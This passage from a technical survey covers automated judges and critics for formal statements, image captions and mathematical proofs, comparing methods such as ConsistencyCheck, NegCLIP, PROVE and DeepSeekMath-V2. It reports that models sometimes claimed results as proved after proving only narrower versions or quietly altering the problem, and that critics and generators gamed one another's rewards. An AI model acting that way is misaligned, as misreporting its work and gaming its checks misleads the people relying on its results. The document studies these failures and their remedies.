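| ReForm-8B | 13.9 | 30.6 |

The model had the lower error rates even though its figures include statements that did not compile, meaning Lean rejected them as malformed. The comparison is rough because the two sets may not cover exactly the same problems. Based on the paper's compilation rates, about 12% of the model's statements that compiled were unfaithful on each benchmark.

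Other models often produced statements that compiled but had the wrong meaning. The next table shows averages over four benchmarks, with a language model judging the meaning.

| Model | Compiled (%) | Compiled and judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-V1-32B-Workbook | 68.9 | 19.5 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 73.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 77.3 | 50.1 |
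| ReForm-32B | 87.3 | 72.7 |

A developer who tested only whether statements compile would rank the first model above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 produced more than twice as many faithful translations. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better.

### Language models as judges of translations

Chen and colleagues also published ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 expert-labelled statements, to test whether models can recognise a faithful translation. The last column below is an estimate based on the paper's precision and recall, which imply that about 62% of the statements were faithful.

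| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Faithful statements accepted (%) | Unfaithful statements accepted (%, estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 96.9 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 17 |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1 | 87.3 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 23 |
| QwQ | 77.9 | 95.4 | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2 | 93.3 | 49 |

A judge that accepted everything would be right about 62% of the time. Gemini had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 accepted far fewer bad translations, so it might be better for filtering statements before anyone tries to prove them.

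CriticLean is a critic trained for this task, and its accuracy depends on the material. *MathAtlas* (2026) introduced a newer test, MA-Align, on which CriticLean's accuracy dropped notably. GPT-5.2 with a carefully designed prompt outperformed CriticLean on MA-Align by 6% on definitions and 5% on statements, but did worse than CriticLean on ConsistencyCheck. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage on MA-Align may come from the examples in its prompt, which came from the same source as the test.

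*FormaRL* (2025) tested judges on errors planted by a language model, which added, removed or changed conditions in correct statements. The judges caught fewer of these errors on ProofNet than on miniF2F, and also accepted fewer of the correct statements.

Some newer methods compare the original problem with its formal version part by part. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists every condition and conclusion in the original problem and looks for each one in the formal version. It rejects the translation if it finds a single serious mismatch, such as an added condition, whereas an average score could let correct parts offset the error. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) provides a benchmark for such judges, with labels that show which part of a statement is unfaithful or missing.

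Another method is back-translation. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), one model is given only the Lean code and describes it in English, so it cannot use the original text to fill gaps in the code.

The timing of the check matters as well. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) presents a system that compares each Lean statement with the source paper before trying to prove it, and later confirms that the statement has not changed. The system found the known error in each of the three published statistics papers it was tested on. With Lean but without KAPPA, the same language model reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions.

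### Equivalence checking

An equivalence check compares a new translation, A, with a reference statement, B, by searching for a proof of B from A and a proof of A from B. If it finds both, neither statement is stronger than the other, even if they look different. For example, *x* > 3 and *x* ≥ 4 would pass if *x* is a natural number. The two readings of the student sentence would fail because only one implies the other.

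The proofs also have to use the statement they start from. If A and B are both theorems, one can prove B without using A, which would make 2 + 2 = 4 equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A checker therefore has to restrict the permitted steps. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* uses language models to judge the two implications, and its rubric also requires the statements to be similar in meaning.

If the search finds no proof, the statements may still be equivalent. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), the equivalence checker BEq certifies only some of the translations, so the evaluation also uses language-model judges and human reviewers.

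Equivalence checking requires a correct reference. If the reference contains a mistake, the check passes translations that repeat the mistake and fails those that correct it. A perfect translator could fail on more than a third of ProofNet's problems if its human-written statements were used as references. A new problem has no reference, and writing a trustworthy one requires solving the same translation problem. Checking two independent translations against each other can reveal a disagreement, but both translators may have misread the problem in the same way.

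### Which requests can be formalized

In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura offers the rule of thumb that Lean can verify whatever you can express in mathematics. His example is a program that reads from a list of ten elements, where the position must always be at least 0 and less than 10. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes an AI-written version of the compression library zlib, which comes with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

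Even that theorem leaves out part of what users want. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. To rule this out, the developer would need a further requirement on the size of the output.

Some claims can be formalized but take a lot of work. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses a classic proof that comes down to a single formula. A full Lean version would also have to show that a computer can evaluate the formula in a reasonable number of steps. Fortnow had left this out of an earlier post as too obvious to mention, but found it very complicated to formalize.

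Proof checkers are only partly suited to requests about images and events. Lean could check a list of objects with their coordinates, or a list of events in order, without error. But as with GenEval and DoveScore, a model has to extract the list first, and the proof does not cover mistakes in that extraction.

For other requests, nobody can write down a complete set of conditions. A program can verify that a poem has 14 lines but not that it is moving. There is also no agreed formula for what makes a summary misleading. Mathematical solutions in ordinary prose could often be translated into formal statements in principle, but until someone does this, developers have to rely on prompted models or trained critics.

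## Judges trained to catch structural errors

A developer who cannot write down a formal requirement can still collect examples of errors and train a critic on them. This training reliably makes critics better at catching errors like those in the examples, but it helps less with unfamiliar errors. Few developers have trained a generator against such a critic.

### Retraining CLIP on swapped captions

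Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced NegCLIP, an early remedy for embedding scorers, in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. They first showed that the usual tests depend little on word order. When they shuffled the words in every caption of a collection, most models still matched captions with images almost as well as before.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding two kinds of difficult material to each training batch:

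- A program swaps parts of each caption. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
- For each image, the batch also includes a similar image with its own captions.

CLIP now has to score an image's own caption higher than the swapped version, so it can't succeed just by recognising a horse and a zebra. The largest gains were on word order. When the model had to pick the original COCO caption from five arrangements of its words, accuracy rose from 46% to 86% (guessing gives 20%).

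That test closely resembles the training, and NegCLIP barely improved on Winoground. Training on swapped captions can also cause false rejections. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found that a version of CLIP trained this way gave lower scores to captions that had been reworded without changing their meaning. Training on correct rewordings as well as wrong ones reduced the problem.

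Later methods have made modest progress. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of CLIP on 16 benchmarks. The best averaged 56% to 58%, compared with 52% for the original. All of the best models were trained on COCO, which also supplies images for several of the benchmarks. Koishigarina and colleagues' single-matrix correction matched NegCLIP, but it did slightly worse on some benchmarks when they fitted the matrix on captions from a collection other than COCO. They attribute the drop to the similarity between COCO and the tests.

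### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (ICML 2026), Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested whether such gains depend on the same combinations appearing in the training data. They made synthetic test sets with three levels of familiarity. For example, the training data might contain red cubes and blue spheres, but no green cones or yellow rings.

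| Split | Example | Combinations seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully seen | A red cube and a blue sphere | Both |
| Partially unseen | A red cube and a green cone | One |
| Fully unseen | A green cone and a yellow ring | Neither |

All nine versions of CLIP were less accurate on each split than on the one before. A model that had learned a general rule for binding colours to objects should do about equally well on all three splits.

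Peng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in existing benchmarks, using COCO captions as a stand-in for the training data. On ARO's attribution test, combinations in the correct captions appeared in COCO 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. A model can therefore do well without the image by choosing the more familiar caption. If the two percentages are shares of captions, a model that did this, and guessed when both captions or neither were familiar, would be right about 69% of the time (0.5 + (0.798 − 0.418)/2). NegCLIP scores only slightly higher, at 71%. This does not prove that NegCLIP follows the rule, but it means that its score is weak evidence of binding.

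The advantage disappears in examples where all the combinations appear in COCO or none do. When Peng and colleagues used only those examples, the ranking of the models changed. Only 1.2% of the examples had no familiar combination, so ARO hardly tests unfamiliar bindings. Accuracy on two other benchmarks also fell with unfamiliar combinations, though the results were noisier.

The weakness is not inherent in embedding scorers. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained similar models from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects, and tested them only on objects absent from training. The models did little better than one that ignored binding when training covered few of the possible objects, but became almost perfect when it covered a large share of them. Such coverage is feasible for simple shapes but much harder for photographs.

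### PROVE: one model alters, judges and repairs

A fixed set of wrong captions can become too easy as the judge improves. PROVE, which Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, introduced, generates new ones throughout training. A single VLM plays three roles, each with its own instructions, in a loop of four steps:

1. As the Mutator, it changes one object, attribute, count or relation in a correct caption. In one example, "four divers" becomes "five divers".
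2. As the Verifier, it decides whether the altered caption fits the image and gives a reason, such as that the image shows four divers.
3. As the Repairer, it uses the image, the verdict and the reason to correct the caption.
4. As the Verifier again, it judges the repaired caption.

Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the two verdicts, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

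Mutator: 1.0 · [*y*₁ = 1] + 0.5 · [*y*₂ = 0] − 0.3 · *C*_M

Repairer: 0.8 · [*y*₂ = 1] + 0.7 · [*y*₁ ≠ *y*₂] − 0.3 · *C*_R.

The cost *C*_M grows with the length of the text the Mutator replaces, and *C*_R grows with the number of words the Repairer changes. Excluding these costs, the rewards for the four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Altered caption | Repaired caption | Mutator | Repairer |
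|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Accepted | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accepted | Accepted | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Accepted | Rejected | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The Mutator earns reward by finding errors that the Verifier misses, and the Repairer earns the most when the Verifier rejects the altered caption and then accepts the correction. Neither formula directly rewards a correct verdict. The Verifier changes only because it shares its weights with the other two roles, which learn to create and correct errors.

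The rewards also depend entirely on the model's own verdicts. If the Verifier accepts a false repair, the Repairer receives the same reward as for a true one.

### Gains and losses from self-play

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small VLM, on 48,000 captioned images. The table shows its scores in percent. The first four rows make up the main average, and the last three are means over three training runs.

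| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARO | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| VL-CheckList (objects, attributes, relations) | 83.6 | 87.5 |
| ColorSwap | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| FG-OVD (fine details of objects) | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| **Average of the four** | **83.2** | **86.9** |
| Winoground, group score | 49.0 | 50.75 |
| ViVerBench (visual verification) | 55.2 | 53.1 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 40.8 | 40.4 |
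| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 73.8 | 72.9 |

On ARO's relation test, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 76.9%. On Winoground, the model got only seven more of the 400 examples right. Its accuracy on single choices between two options rose more, from 69.5% to 75.6%, so it improved on individual comparisons but still seldom got a whole group right.

The form of the training errors may partly explain this. The Mutator replaces one continuous piece of text and incurs a penalty that grows with its length. Changing "red cube" to "blue cube" therefore incurs a small penalty, while swapping the colours of two objects takes a longer edit. The paper's example of a relation error changes "standing indoors" to "standing outside", which introduces a new word and leaves everyone's role the same, whereas Winoground's paired captions use the same words in a different order.

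The 2.0-point drop on ViVerBench matters most for a judge because that benchmark tests verification on a wider range of visual tasks. The drop was well outside the variation between training runs, unlike the small drop on MMMU.

Huang and colleagues also compared PROVE with simpler ways of training the same model on the same images.

| Training | Average of the four benchmarks (%) | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
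|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | |
| Fixed set of altered captions | 85.0 | 48.0 |
| Verdicts copied from a larger VLM | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| PROVE | 86.9 | 88.0 |

Using a fixed set of errors gave about half the gain and took little more than half the computing time. PROVE scored only 0.6 points higher than distillation, which trains a judge to copy a larger one, and the average over three PROVE runs was slightly lower than the run in the table. PROVE's main advantage is that it does not need a larger judge, which matters most to a developer whose model is already among the strongest.

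### Errors that PROVE did not train on

To test whether the gains extend to new kinds of error, Huang and colleagues repeated the training three times, each time leaving out one type of alteration. They kept the amount of training the same and measured accuracy on the omitted type.

| Type left out | Before training (%) | Trained without it (%) | Trained with it (%) | Share of the gain kept (%) |
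|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.1 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 52 |
| Attribute | 78.1 | 81.1 | 84.1 | 50 |
| Relation | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 48 |

About half of each gain therefore came from general practice at comparing captions with images, and the other half required examples of the specific error. The paper reports no such result for counts, and negation is not among the four types of alteration. The model repaired 48.6% of captions when each had two errors, compared with 62.7% when each had one.

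### Does the model reinforce its own mistakes?

During training, the share of repaired captions that the Verifier accepted rose from 36.0% to 63.3%. Either better repairs or a more lenient Verifier could have caused this rise, so Huang and colleagues compared the steps of the loop with labels from outside it.

| Outside check | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The alteration creates a real, local error | 82.4 | 92.1 |
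| The verdict is correct | 71.5 | 84.7 |
| The repair is faithful and minimal | 55.2 | 73.4 |
| The whole loop is correct | 40.8 | 64.2 |

On a separate, fixed set of captions, the share of correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 83.6%, so the improvement was real. However, more than a third of the loops still contained a mistake. The paper gives few details of how the audit worked. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared Verifier can still reinforce its own perceptual errors.

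Sharing weights still worked better than the alternatives they tried. The average fell to 85.1% when they kept the Verifier fixed at its original weights, and to 86.1% when they put a fixed outside judge in the loop. But the model's own acceptance rate did not reliably track progress. Between steps 450 and 600, that rate rose by ten points while the average on a broader group of benchmarks fell slightly.

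The Repairer trains against the Verifier, but it writes captions, and the loop keeps changing the Verifier. Training an image generator against the finished judge would be a different test. Huang and colleagues tested PROVE only as a judge, whereas Hong and colleagues used ArtifactReward to train image generators.

### Perception-Judge: ranking answers by the damage done

PROVE learns from wrong captions, while Perception-Judge, from *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, learns from wrong answers to questions about images. The paper first separates two reasons why a judge may prefer a visually false answer: it may misread the image, or it may read the image correctly when asked directly but still prefer the false answer when grading. The table shows how often each happened when one answer was correct and the other contained a visual error.

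| Judge | Misread the image (%) | Read it correctly but chose wrongly (%) | Total errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Perception-Judge | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

Better visual perception alone would fix fewer than half of the first two judges' errors. These judges were much better at rejecting bad answers when the reasoning was also bad, which suggests that they relied on the quality of the argument to spot them.

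The training data removes that clue. For each correct answer, a model writes two incorrect versions. One has a false colour, count or spatial relation but keeps the same reasoning, and the other has both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the one with only the visual error second, and the one with both errors last.

The reward depends on the Levenshtein distance between the judge's ranking and the correct one, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. With three answers, every wrong ranking is exactly two edits away. A judge that swaps the two flawed answers therefore gets the same reward as one that puts the worst answer first, although only the second ranks a flawed answer above the correct one.

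*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* trained two versions of a judge on about 3,000 examples and compared their verdicts with people's. The table shows results on one benchmark. Higher is better except in the last row, which measures distance from the human ranking.

| Task | Flex-Judge, before / after | Qwen3-VL-4B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | 0.404 / 0.466 | 0.419 / 0.457 |
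| Comparing two, ties allowed | 0.514 / 0.520 | 0.543 / 0.554 |
| Comparing two, no ties | 0.623 / 0.645 | 0.663 / 0.691 |
| Ranking several (distance) | 0.517 / 0.505 | 0.498 / 0.444 |

Both models improved on every task, but only slightly at comparing two answers. People's preferences also depend on much besides visual accuracy, so the benchmark cannot show whether the judge learned to detect types of error it was not trained on. PROVE lets the judge under training decide which answer is right, whereas this method fixes the order when the data is made, which removes one way for a judge to reinforce its mistakes. The published results measure judging, so they do not show how well the judge would work as a reward for a generator.

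### A proof critic and a critic of its criticism

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) built a critic for mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose, then trained a generator against it.

The critic reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives the proof a score *s′*. The score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If their score is *s*, the critic's basic reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

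A critic can earn this reward by giving the right score for an invented reason. If a proof is missing a case in step 4, the critic can complain about a correct calculation in step 2 and still earn full reward. A generator that relied on the critic's comments would repair the wrong step.

Shao and colleagues closed the gap with a second critic, called a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in the first critic's analysis exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on a sample of analyses graded by mathematicians. They then multiplied the first critic's basic reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an accurate score with invented faults receives little or no reward.

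The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the quality ratings came from the second critic, whose grades had also served as the reward. Part of the rise could therefore come from analyses that earned higher grades without being better.

### Training a generator against the critic

The generator writes a proof and then grades its own work in the same format as the critic. Its reward is

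0.76 · (critic's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (reward for the self-assessment).

The second part depends on how close the generator's own score is to the critic's and on whether its analysis is sound. The table shows the highest possible total for five cases.

| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
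| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for reporting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it. But the critic supplies every number used to calculate the reward, so a fault that the critic misses doesn't lower it.

The generator and critic are also closely related, because Shao and colleagues started the generator from the critic's weights, then combined writing and checking proofs in one model, from which they trained the next critic. To label new proofs, they had the critic analyse each proof many times and ran several further checks to confirm any faults it reported. They labelled a proof "correct" if no faults were confirmed. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

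Repeated checks help with faults that the critic sometimes detects. A critic that detects a fault one time in ten will miss it in all of 64 independent attempts only about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). If the critic never detects a certain kind of fault, more attempts won't help, and the wrong proof enters the next round of training as a correct example.

The strongest evidence against a general collapse comes from mathematicians who graded the finished proofs. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's system refined a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed every check, and it usually identified the real faults in its other attempts. The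 paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own critic graded the proofs.

A generator can also satisfy a critic by changing the problem without saying so. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case. The resulting proof can be valid, so a critic that checks only the steps will accept it. DeepSeek instructs its critic to give a score of 0 to a solution that does not address the required problem.

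Joint training can also fail if the critic is rewarded for judging whatever the generator produces. *V₁* (2026) describes how a program-writing model can start to produce empty or plainly wrong solutions because these are easy for the critic to reject. Both models then settle into this pattern and learn nothing useful. Training the critic only on pairs with at least one correct solution removes the incentive to produce bad ones.

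### Newer proof critics

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic in a similar way in *AdvancedMathBench*. An outside model compared the critic's explanations with mathematicians' analyses, so the critic did not help to grade itself. The table shows how each addition changed the results on 94 proofs held out from training.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs accepted (%) |
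|---|---|---|
| Base model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.1 | 48.4 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1 | 27.9 |
| Plus more proofs graded by experts | 56.8 | 20.2 |
| Plus repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4 | 23.0 |
| Plus a rule that all eight checks must accept | 79.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort, for comparison | 63.2 | 20.0 |

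Rewarding the critic for its reasons reduced false acceptances without increasing false rejections. Most of the extra proofs graded by experts were wrong, and training on them made the critic reject too often. Adding repaired proofs to the training data corrected this, much as correct rewordings helped CLIP.

The last addition shows that one critic's verdicts on the same proof are strongly correlated. If the eight checks had been independent, almost no invalid proofs would have passed all eight, and only 19% of the valid ones would have (0.814⁸). In fact, 15% of the invalid proofs passed all eight, so the critic often repeated its mistake on the same proof.

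On the full set of 888 proofs, prompted frontier models also accepted between 27% (GPT-5.5) and 62% (Claude Opus 4.8) of the invalid ones. A model that rarely made a kind of error when writing proofs could still miss it when judging them. Only two of GPT-5.5's own 94 failed proofs had an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step as their main fault, but 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted as a judge did. Kong and colleagues used their critic to grade other models' proofs and did not train a generator against it.

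Both of these critics needed mathematicians to label proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used the proof checker Lean instead. A model writes every step of a proof in both English and Lean, and Lean checks the formal version. A second model tries to filter out failures that come only from the notation. The critic is then trained on the English steps and their labels, and never sees Lean code. The errors are ones the model made while trying to prove the theorem, so nobody had to decide in advance which kinds to plant.

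The next table compares versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Human labels come from PRM800K, an older collection of step-by-step solutions. Each row uses its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
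| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

The gains carried over well to two outside tests of difficult proofs, but hardly at all to ProcessBench. One likely reason is that LeanPRM can count a true but poorly justified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. A critic therefore learns the standard for errors used in its training data, which may be stricter than the developer wants.

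Some of Lean's labels are also wrong for the English text. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labeled faulty from the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 26 of them to be sound. In most of those cases, the formal version had failed because of notation. Training on such labels could teach the critic to reject good steps.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the critic to choose among finished proofs, which is a milder test than training. Its choices improved as the number of candidates grew, while the critic trained on human labels stayed close to chance.
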